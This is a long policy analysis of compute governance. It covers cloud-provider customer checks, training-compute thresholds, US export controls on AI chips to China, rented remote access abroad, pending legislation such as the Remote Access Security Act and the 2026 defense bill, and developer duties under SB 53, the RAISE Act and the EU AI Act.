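Heim and colleagues also start from diminishing returns but reach a different conclusion. A clearly better model usually takes about ten times the compute of the one before it, so a developer can't easily build the next generation while staying under a threshold just above today's models. Both arguments could be right. If serious danger begins at a fixed level of ability, cheaper training will eventually let developers reach it without any provider watching. Oversight of large clusters will stay useful for longer if the danger comes mainly from the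 newest and most capable models.

Some models with dangerous uses might never need a large cluster. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, an amount of computation that four eight-GPU H100 servers could do in 90 days. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute rules are a poor fit for such models, because rules strict enough to cover them would also burden a lot of harmless work.

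A training threshold can also miss improvements made after the main training run. Developers can get better answers from a finished model by using more computing on each question. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers whether cloud providers could watch for misuse that relies on this extra computing, and suggests that such misuse probably would not require enough of it to stand out.

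Small amounts of further training can also change a model's behavior. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. *How to Catch a GPU* includes a proposal for a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on training after the main run. That limit would cover more cases, though still not a $200 job, and providers would have to check many more customers because 32 H100s could reach it in 90 days.

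### Dispersed training and confidentiality

A developer that could train across many small sites would be harder to find. Training runs over the public internet have so far been much smaller than those for leading models. Sastry and colleagues expect that a frontier run would need enormous resources even if it were spread across many sites, though they consider progress in this kind of training a real threat to their argument.

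Customers might also split a job among several providers to stay under the threshold, as some bank customers split up their transactions. Heim and colleagues reply that a model with ten times the threshold's compute would need more than ten providers with large clusters to spare. This argument is weaker for a model only slightly above the threshold, which would need far fewer providers. Providers could compare records to catch such cases, but US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell one another. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance on this, and note that US authorities have already allowed companies to share information on cybersecurity threats.

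*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that existing rules lack an independent technical check on whether developers report their training compute accurately and disclose every run. Cloud providers' records could partly fill this gap, but the paper notes that nobody has tested cloud reporting against deliberate deception.

Oversight also raises confidentiality problems for honest customers. Developers treat the amount of compute used to train a model as a trade secret, and sometimes only a few employees know the details. A government database of large training runs would attract spies. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, has objected that know-your-customer rules for the cloud conflict with other regulations, including privacy rules.

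Supporters answer that the checks would apply to a small number of companies, while privacy laws such as the EU's mainly protect individuals. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* adds that banks collect and report customer information without anyone regarding it as surveillance of people's finances. This overstates public acceptance, since many people object to financial reporting. The better defense is that a provider can run these checks using business records it already has, without opening the customer's files.

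International reporting is harder to defend. European courts have struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they didn't protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues suggest that a US provider could report a European customer to the customer's own government, which would then share some information with the US government.

### Providers that build AI or own shares in their customers

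An independent cloud provider can check what a developer tells the government. Google, Meta and SpaceX train models largely on their own hardware, so they would be checking themselves. Epoch AI estimates that their AI labs had 52 percent of the computing power used by the five leading developers at the end of 2025.

Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to these companies and add direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers. They compare the problem to corporations running their own banks. Their answer is reasonable, but the government would have to do much of the checking itself, so for about half of the leading developers' computing, the provider wouldn't save the regulator much work.

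OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, but some of their largest providers own shares in them. If one of these providers reported a violation, it could lose revenue and reduce the value of its investment. Heim and colleagues warn that such ties create unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports.

A provider that competes with its customer might have the opposite incentive. It could be too quick to report the rival, delay the rival's access during an investigation, or learn about the rival's plans from the required paperwork.

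Heim and colleagues suggest licensing the providers, making spot checks and keeping a register of chip sales. They would also use antitrust law to limit the partnerships with the worst conflicts of interest. A simpler protection would be to have providers report facts, such as chip-hours and customer names, and let only the regulator decide whether there was a violation.

### Private control over who can build AI

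The concentration that makes oversight practical also gives a few companies a great deal of control over AI development. A provider can turn down a customer or favor its own lab when chips are scarce, without any government's approval. From early 2027, SpaceX can likewise end its contracts with its rival Anthropic at short notice.

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues saw little sign that cloud providers were using this power for political or ideological purposes, but thought providers might do so in the future. They compared it to the power social media companies have over what people can say on their platforms.

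Large technology companies have already taken sides in a war. In 2017 Microsoft proposed that the industry become a neutral "Digital Switzerland" that wouldn't help any government attack another. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Microsoft helped defend Ukrainian government networks, and SpaceX gave Ukraine free access to its Starlink satellites. Heim and colleagues take this as evidence that voluntary promises of neutrality have limits. Although many people would approve of helping Ukraine, company executives made both decisions.

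New duties could strengthen the largest providers further. Amazon or Microsoft can easily pay for a compliance department, while a small provider may avoid customers above the threshold. If developers also needed a license, established companies could lobby for conditions that new competitors can't meet. Egan and Heim welcome Microsoft's call for know-your-customer checks on the cloud as a sign of goodwill from the industry, but warn that regulators who depend on companies for expertise may end up serving those companies' interests.

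More competition would weaken private control, though regulators would then have more providers to supervise. Competition and oversight are still compatible. Asad Ramzanali proposes know-your-customer rules in "Why the Cloud Needs Competition", the article to which *Closing the Remote Access Loop* responds, and banking regulators supervise thousands of institutions. But the argument that oversight will be inexpensive because there are so few providers becomes weaker as competition grows.

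### Government control over who can build AI

A government that can order providers to cut off a customer could use that power against a political opponent, a critic or a foreign competitor. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield warn that governing compute can "entrench authoritarian regimes" and that some things are better left ungoverned. Sastry and colleagues add that central control has often led to poor economic decisions and the suppression of dissent.

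Other countries have particular reason to worry about the United States, which has most of the largest data centers and great influence over chip exports. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to demand data from more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. China's 2017 intelligence law requires Chinese companies to assist its intelligence services. Developers in other countries may not want either government to receive reports on their training runs.

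If only one country imposed checks, customers could move to providers in another. Heim and colleagues discuss a club of countries that would sell advanced chips only to places with adequate oversight. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* similarly suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on taking part in regulation. Either arrangement would make rules harder to escape, but the countries that control the chip supply could then dictate terms to everyone else.

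US export policy already applies to foreign data centers. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes much further and proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" to prevent training above a critical threshold. Governments would restrict access to large clusters or require controls in the hardware. The operators of such a system would decide whether anyone could build a more powerful model.

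Sastry and colleagues discuss dividing the decision on whether a planned training run may go ahead among several parties, each with a vote or a veto. Some nuclear weapons similarly have locks that need more than one authorized person to open. Shared control would make it harder for one government to abuse the system, but a single veto could block a useful project, and every party would need to see sensitive information about the run.

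They also recommend more ordinary safeguards. Rules should apply only to very large clusters, and governments should review the rules regularly. Companies should be able to comment on proposed rules and challenge decisions in court. Inspectors and public reports would help expose abuse. Other industries already use such safeguards, which would work best for limited duties such as record keeping. They offer much less protection against a government that already controls its courts and inspectors.

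### Public compute

Governments can also reduce private control of computing by providing it themselves. Sastry and colleagues describe three public programs: the National AI Research Resource in the United States, the AI Research Resource in Britain and the EU's EuroHPC supercomputers. The US and British programs aim to help researchers who can't afford the computing that companies use. Without such help, more professors leave for industry, and fewer people outside the companies can check the companies' claims.

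A government can buy credits from existing cloud providers or build its own supercomputer. Credits are quicker to arrange and need no new institution, but the money goes to the same large providers. A public supercomputer gives a country more independence, especially outside the United States and China, but it needs its own expert staff.

Heim, Anderljung and Belfield suggest giving public computing to projects in areas such as health, clean energy and defense against AI misuse, and to poorer countries. They also raise the idea of a large government reserve that could speed up or slow down AI progress by changing how much computing is available. Such a reserve would again give a government a lot of influence over who can build AI.

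A public program would need billions of dollars to compete with the leading developers. A project with one final training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need $0.9 billion to $2.2 billion of computing if experiments took the same share of computing as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai.

Public programs can do more with the same money by studying and testing existing models. Testing a model takes far less computing than training it, so a university with a modest cluster can check a company's claims about its model if the company gives it access.

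## How export controls and cloud rules have worked in practice

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of its fastest AI chips to China. For most of that time, a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips from a data center in Indonesia, Japan or even the United States. By December 2026, the US government had begun to restrict these rentals, and Congress was considering a bill that would go further. But most of the duties in force apply to companies that sell chips or develop models, and few apply to companies that rent out computing power.

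### The 2022 limits and the chips made to fit them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first rule on October 7, 2022. A seller needed a license to send a chip to China if it reached both of these limits:

- a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in the format
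- a transfer rate of 600 GB per second to other chips, counting both directions

The A100 only just reached both export-control thresholds. Its BF16 rate of 312 teraFLOPS, multiplied by 16 bits, gives a score of 4,992, and its NVLink connections carry exactly 600 GB per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and later the H800, which kept the full BF16 speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower links.

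| Chip | Performance score | NVLink | License for China, 2022 rule | License for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | No | No |

Slower links lengthen training surprisingly little. In the GPT-3 example, the traffic inside each server takes 0.9 seconds per training step on H100s and would take about 2 seconds on H800s. The rest of the step takes a little over 9 seconds on either chip, so training on H800s would take about 11 percent longer. Software that sends data while the GPUs compute could reduce the delay, and a developer can also arrange the work to avoid this traffic, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-V3.

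In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on links and required a license for any chip with a score of 4,800 or more, which covered the A800 and H800. It also added a limit on performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, so that buyers couldn't get the same computing power from more small, fast chips. The rule also covered sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, could no longer buy the chips freely, but it could still rent them.

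Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. It has only about 15 percent of the H100's BF16 speed but reads 4 TB per second from memory, more than the H100's 3.35. That makes it poor for training but good for generating text. The 2023 rule limited arithmetic speed but not memory bandwidth, and this gap mattered more as developers began to use reinforcement learning, in which models generate large amounts of text during training. The US government started requiring a license for the H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer to grant licenses.

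### Selling the H200 to China

In January 2026 BIS relaxed its rules for faster chips, replacing a "presumption of denial" with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The new policy covers chips with a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB per second. The H200 does as much arithmetic as the H100, so its score is more than three times the 2022 limit. Nvidia's B200, with a score of 36,000, is still above the new limit.

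David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that the United States would have more influence if Chinese AI ran on American chips. In this view, strict controls had cost American companies revenue and helped the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon gain customers. The US Treasury would also collect a 25 percent tariff on the chips, though critics question whether the tariff is legal.

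The policy has brought Nvidia little business. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in its latest quarter. Even when the US licenses a sale, the buyer's government can discourage it. China's government had shown little enthusiasm for the H200 and was pressing its technology companies to use Chinese chips.

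### Why renting was treated differently

When a Chinese company rents an H100 in another country, the chip stays where it is and only data crosses the border. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that its powers didn't cover cloud services, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Cloud providers have built their compliance systems around that reading for nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

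This interpretation made sense when customers mainly rented servers for websites and databases. It fits poorly with controls meant to limit training, because a developer can train a model on a chip without physical access to it.

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) distinguishes two legal routes, renting chips in the United States and renting them abroad. A US company that buys chips for a US data center hasn't exported anything, so BIS has little control over whom it serves. For a data center abroad, BIS can attach conditions to the chips' export license. As of May 2026, it had not historically used that power to restrict cloud customers.

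Most of the documented cases are in Asia. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Tan also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. At least 11 organizations linked to the Chinese state have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in other countries.

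Much less is known about Chinese companies renting GPUs inside the United States. Tan thinks this probably happens, but that the companies prefer to rent elsewhere because US intelligence agencies have more power to collect information within the country.

Tan cites INF Tech's cluster as a reason to doubt that individual renters matter much, calling it orders of magnitude too small to train a new frontier model. That is true compared with the largest data centers of 2026, but at 40 percent of a B200's BF16 peak, the cluster's 2,300 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. That is above the EU's threshold for additional duties and about five times the compute used in DeepSeek-V3's main training run. Tencent's 15,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ operations in under three months if they were all connected for one job.

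IAPS uses an outside estimate that China may be renting 670,000 H100-equivalents, which would increase its total advanced AI computing by about 60 percent in 2026. That percentage is unreliable because it implies that China had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents from other sources, while Epoch AI estimates that smuggling alone may have supplied as many as 1.6 million. Even if the true increase were half as large, renting would be too significant to treat as a minor exception to the chip controls.

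### The powers Commerce already had

Some cloud services needed a license even before the recent changes. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* refers to BIS guidance on "catch-all" controls, which apply to otherwise unrestricted activities when they support a forbidden use. These controls can cover training a model if the provider knows the model is for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Providers usually can't see what a customer is training, so a rule based on what they know will miss most cases.

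BIS went further with the November 2026 rule that Morrison Foerster describes, on chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies. The rule regulates renting by controlling the chips themselves, over which BIS has clear authority once they leave the country. This approach is hard to apply to chips that have never left the United States.

Commerce has also restricted access to models themselves. In 2026 the Secretary of Commerce told Anthropic by letter that it needed a license to export or transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. IAPS explains that the letter relied on controls for military-intelligence users and left unclear whether using a model over the internet counted as exporting it. Despite this uncertainty, Anthropic immediately shut off access. One letter to the developer was enough to restrict these models, but to restrict rented chips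 the government would first have to find out which of a provider's customers to cut off.

### Two rules that never took hold

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer rules that would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and their ultimate owners. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The proposal relied on a 2021 executive order on foreign misuse of US cloud services and on President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the training reports. President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025.

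The department never turned the proposal into a binding rule. In June 2026 a coalition was still asking Congress to require customer checks, in a letter published by the advocacy group FDD Action (2026).

The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 during Biden's last days in office, went much further. It divided the world into close allies, countries such as China that could get almost nothing, and a large middle group whose imports were limited. For most countries in the middle group, the basic limit through 2027 was a total performance score of 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 each. Approved data center operators could get more. The rule also limited how much of their computing power large US cloud companies could place abroad.

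The rule would also have required licenses to export the parameters of the most capable closed models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. IAPS reports that the rule remains unenforced.

The Diffusion Rule would have tested whether a government can control the location of computing worldwide, but it never took effect. Nvidia and countries that faced limits strongly opposed it, so we can learn less from its failure about whether BIS could have counted the chips than about the politics of such a rule.

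### The Remote Access Security Act

A law could give BIS the power it has said it lacks. In 2024 the House passed a bill to do this, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026.

Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a narrower Senate version the month before. The table compares their version with the amendment to the annual defense bill that the House sponsor, Mike Lawler, offered in June 2026 (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

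| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Any foreign person | Those tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Technology covered | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced AI chips |
| Kind of access | Any network connection | Infrastructure rented through a cloud |
| Duration | No end date | Ten years |

The ten-year limit comes from PolicyRisk's summary, *S. 3519*. The Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* also covers only customers who connect from outside the United States.

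Both versions would allow BIS to require licenses but would not oblige it to. The House amendment covers remote access only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office, gives the example of a Chinese company that wants to rent a cluster of controlled chips in an overseas data center. Commerce could require a license if it found that the rental endangered national security.

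FDD Action's coalition letter describes the bill as a way to require customer checks, but Lawler's amendment doesn't require them. If BIS issued rules, providers would have to check in practice, because they can't obey a ban on certain customers without knowing who their customers are.

The definition of a cloud service could matter as much as the list of countries. In infrastructure as a service, a customer rents servers and runs its own software on them. In platform as a service, the provider also manages the software, so a customer can train a model without controlling the servers directly. IAPS warns that the Senate text covers infrastructure services but could miss platform services, even when both use the same chips, and recommends covering both.

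The House text appears to cover finished software used over the internet as well, which could give BIS control over access to American AI models. IAPS is open to this if Congress sets clear limits. Without them, BIS could use a law written to stop Chinese companies from training on American chips to restrict who may use an American chatbot.

### The defense bill of December 2026

Congress moved the chip measures forward by attaching them to the defense authorization bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text came out on December 8, 2026, and that the House could vote that week. The bill would make Commerce require a license for remote use of AI chips. This is stronger than the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department decide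 whether to require one.

The bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The ban comes from the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Senator Jim Banks added to the Senate's defense bill in July. According to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), his version would also require Commerce to certify, before licensing less advanced chips, that the exports wouldn't reduce US supply or give unauthorized parties remote access. Congress would have 30 days to block a license, according to Faisal.

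Another measure in the package, the Chip Security Act, would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December that smugglers take computers with Nvidia chips into China. Days earlier, Nvidia had announced that specialist clouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. Such tracking could confirm that a chip is still in the right data center but would not identify who is renting it.

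The Cloud Security Act, a separate bill from June 2026, relies on voluntary reporting by cloud providers. Neither Faisal nor Shepardson and Freifeld list it among the chip measures in the defense package. Voluntary reporting would be easy to introduce and might reveal some suspicious customers, but providers with something to hide would have little reason to take part.

### The dispute over restricting cloud access

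Supporters of cloud controls point out that the current law is inconsistent. If training on an H100 in Shanghai is a security risk, they say, so is training on one in Jakarta from an office in Shanghai. They also argue that renting weakens the US position in negotiations, because China has less need to bargain for chips that its companies can rent.

The objections mostly concern side effects. Tan says the United States could use cloud controls only once, so using them early would give up the threat of using them later. This is overstated, because controls can be reversed. The government imposed the H20 license requirement and began granting licenses within months. But customers who switched to Chinese chips in the meantime may not come back.

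China can also retaliate. When the United States extended its export restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies in 2025, China imposed sweeping controls on rare earths, partly in response to US tariffs. The two governments then suspended these measures for a year. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which the US defense industry needs.

Countries that host the data centers would lose business too. According to Tan, much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia will serve Chinese customers under contracts of five to seven years. Operators might buy Chinese chips to avoid the checks, though Chinese chipmakers currently have few to export.

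Renting may even help American intelligence, because US law lets the government collect information about foreigners abroad from US cloud providers, and the providers are technically able to monitor their customers' work. Nobody outside the government can judge how much it learns this way. This potential benefit applies mainly to American providers, while the best-documented rentals include some from Indonesian and Japanese providers.

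Enforcement may be the hardest part. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found that BIS already struggles to enforce the rules on physical chips. Cloud providers would have to do most of the checking, including working out who really controls each customer. Tan suggests starting with companies on the US Entity List, which names organizations that need a license for controlled goods, and auditing customers above a compute threshold. That would be far easier than examining every foreign customer, since most use the cloud for storage, video or office software.

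### Duties on developers and duties on providers

While US rules for cloud providers stalled, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union passed rules for developers.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting compute used for later fine-tuning. Developers must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but requires incident reports within 72 hours. In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold or the developer knows that it will. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks from the model.

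| Rule | Who has the duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| BIS rule on chips in data centers serving Chinese companies | Companies that need a license for the chips | In force since November 19, 2026 |
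| US customer checks for cloud providers | Cloud providers | Proposed in January 2024, not binding |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Chip exporters and data center operators | Never enforced |
| Remote Access Security Act | Cloud providers, if BIS issues rules | Passed by the House only |
| Defense bill's license requirement for remote access | Cloud providers | Not yet law |
| Cloud Security Act | Voluntary for cloud providers | Not law |

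SB 1047, a bill that the California legislature passed in 2024, would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing to train a covered model. Operators would also have needed to be able to shut down a customer's training promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models. A later bill, SB 53, kept a compute threshold for developers but dropped the duties for cluster operators.

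Lawmakers have good reason to regulate developers first. A developer knows what it is training and can test the model, while a cloud provider usually sees only the chips used, the hours rented and the network traffic. Duties on developers also apply in the same way whether a company rents its computing, as OpenAI does, or owns most of it, as Google does.

But these laws depend heavily on developers to count their own compute and report it honestly. A company that failed to report a training run would break the law, but SB 53 would not require any cloud provider to tell California about it. Employees and journalists might reveal the omission if the company were well known. An unknown company with a rented cluster would be harder to notice, so customer checks would add the most in that case.

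### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

Critics of the controls most often cite DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on 2,048 H800s. Those chips had the H100's full BF16 speed, and Nvidia could legally sell them to China until October 2023. The model is good evidence that the 2022 limit on bandwidth between chips was weak, but it doesn't show how DeepSeek would have done if the 2023 rule had applied from the start.

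DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. A founder has reasons to blame outside limits, but in August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips and gone back to Nvidia's, which delayed the release. This suggests that Chinese chips were not yet an easy substitute.

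The gap in computing power is clearer. FDD Action (2026), which supports stricter controls, quotes a Chinese source as saying that US computing power may be "one to two orders of magnitude larger than ours." The ownership estimates roughly support the lower end of that range. The five US hyperscalers owned about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 13 times the 1.1 million that IAPS's figures imply for China without rented chips. Including rented chips would bring China's total to about 1.8 million, close to what OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025.

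It is unclear how much of this gap the controls caused. American companies had more money to spend and began building large clusters earlier, so they would probably have been ahead without any restrictions. But Chinese companies have spent heavily to rent computing power abroad, and smugglers have taken chips into the country, which suggests that the controls have made chips harder to get.

Supporters and critics also measure success differently. One measure is how much computing Chinese developers have, and the evidence suggests that the controls partly limited it, with large leaks. Another is how far behind their best models are, which is harder to interpret because better algorithms can make up for some of the missing chips, and a strong Chinese model doesn't show how much stronger it would have been with more chips.

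Sacks's claim that the controls helped Huawei and Cambricon is plausible, since a ban on Nvidia's best chips leaves Chinese buyers with fewer alternatives to domestic ones. But China was already trying to build its own chip industry before 2022, and its government kept pushing companies toward Chinese chips after the United States offered the H200. Selling more Nvidia chips may therefore do less to slow Huawei than Sacks hoped. The shortage of Chinese chips also suggests that manufacturing limited Huawei's growth more than demand did. The MATCH Act in the defense bill targets that weakness by restricting sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips.
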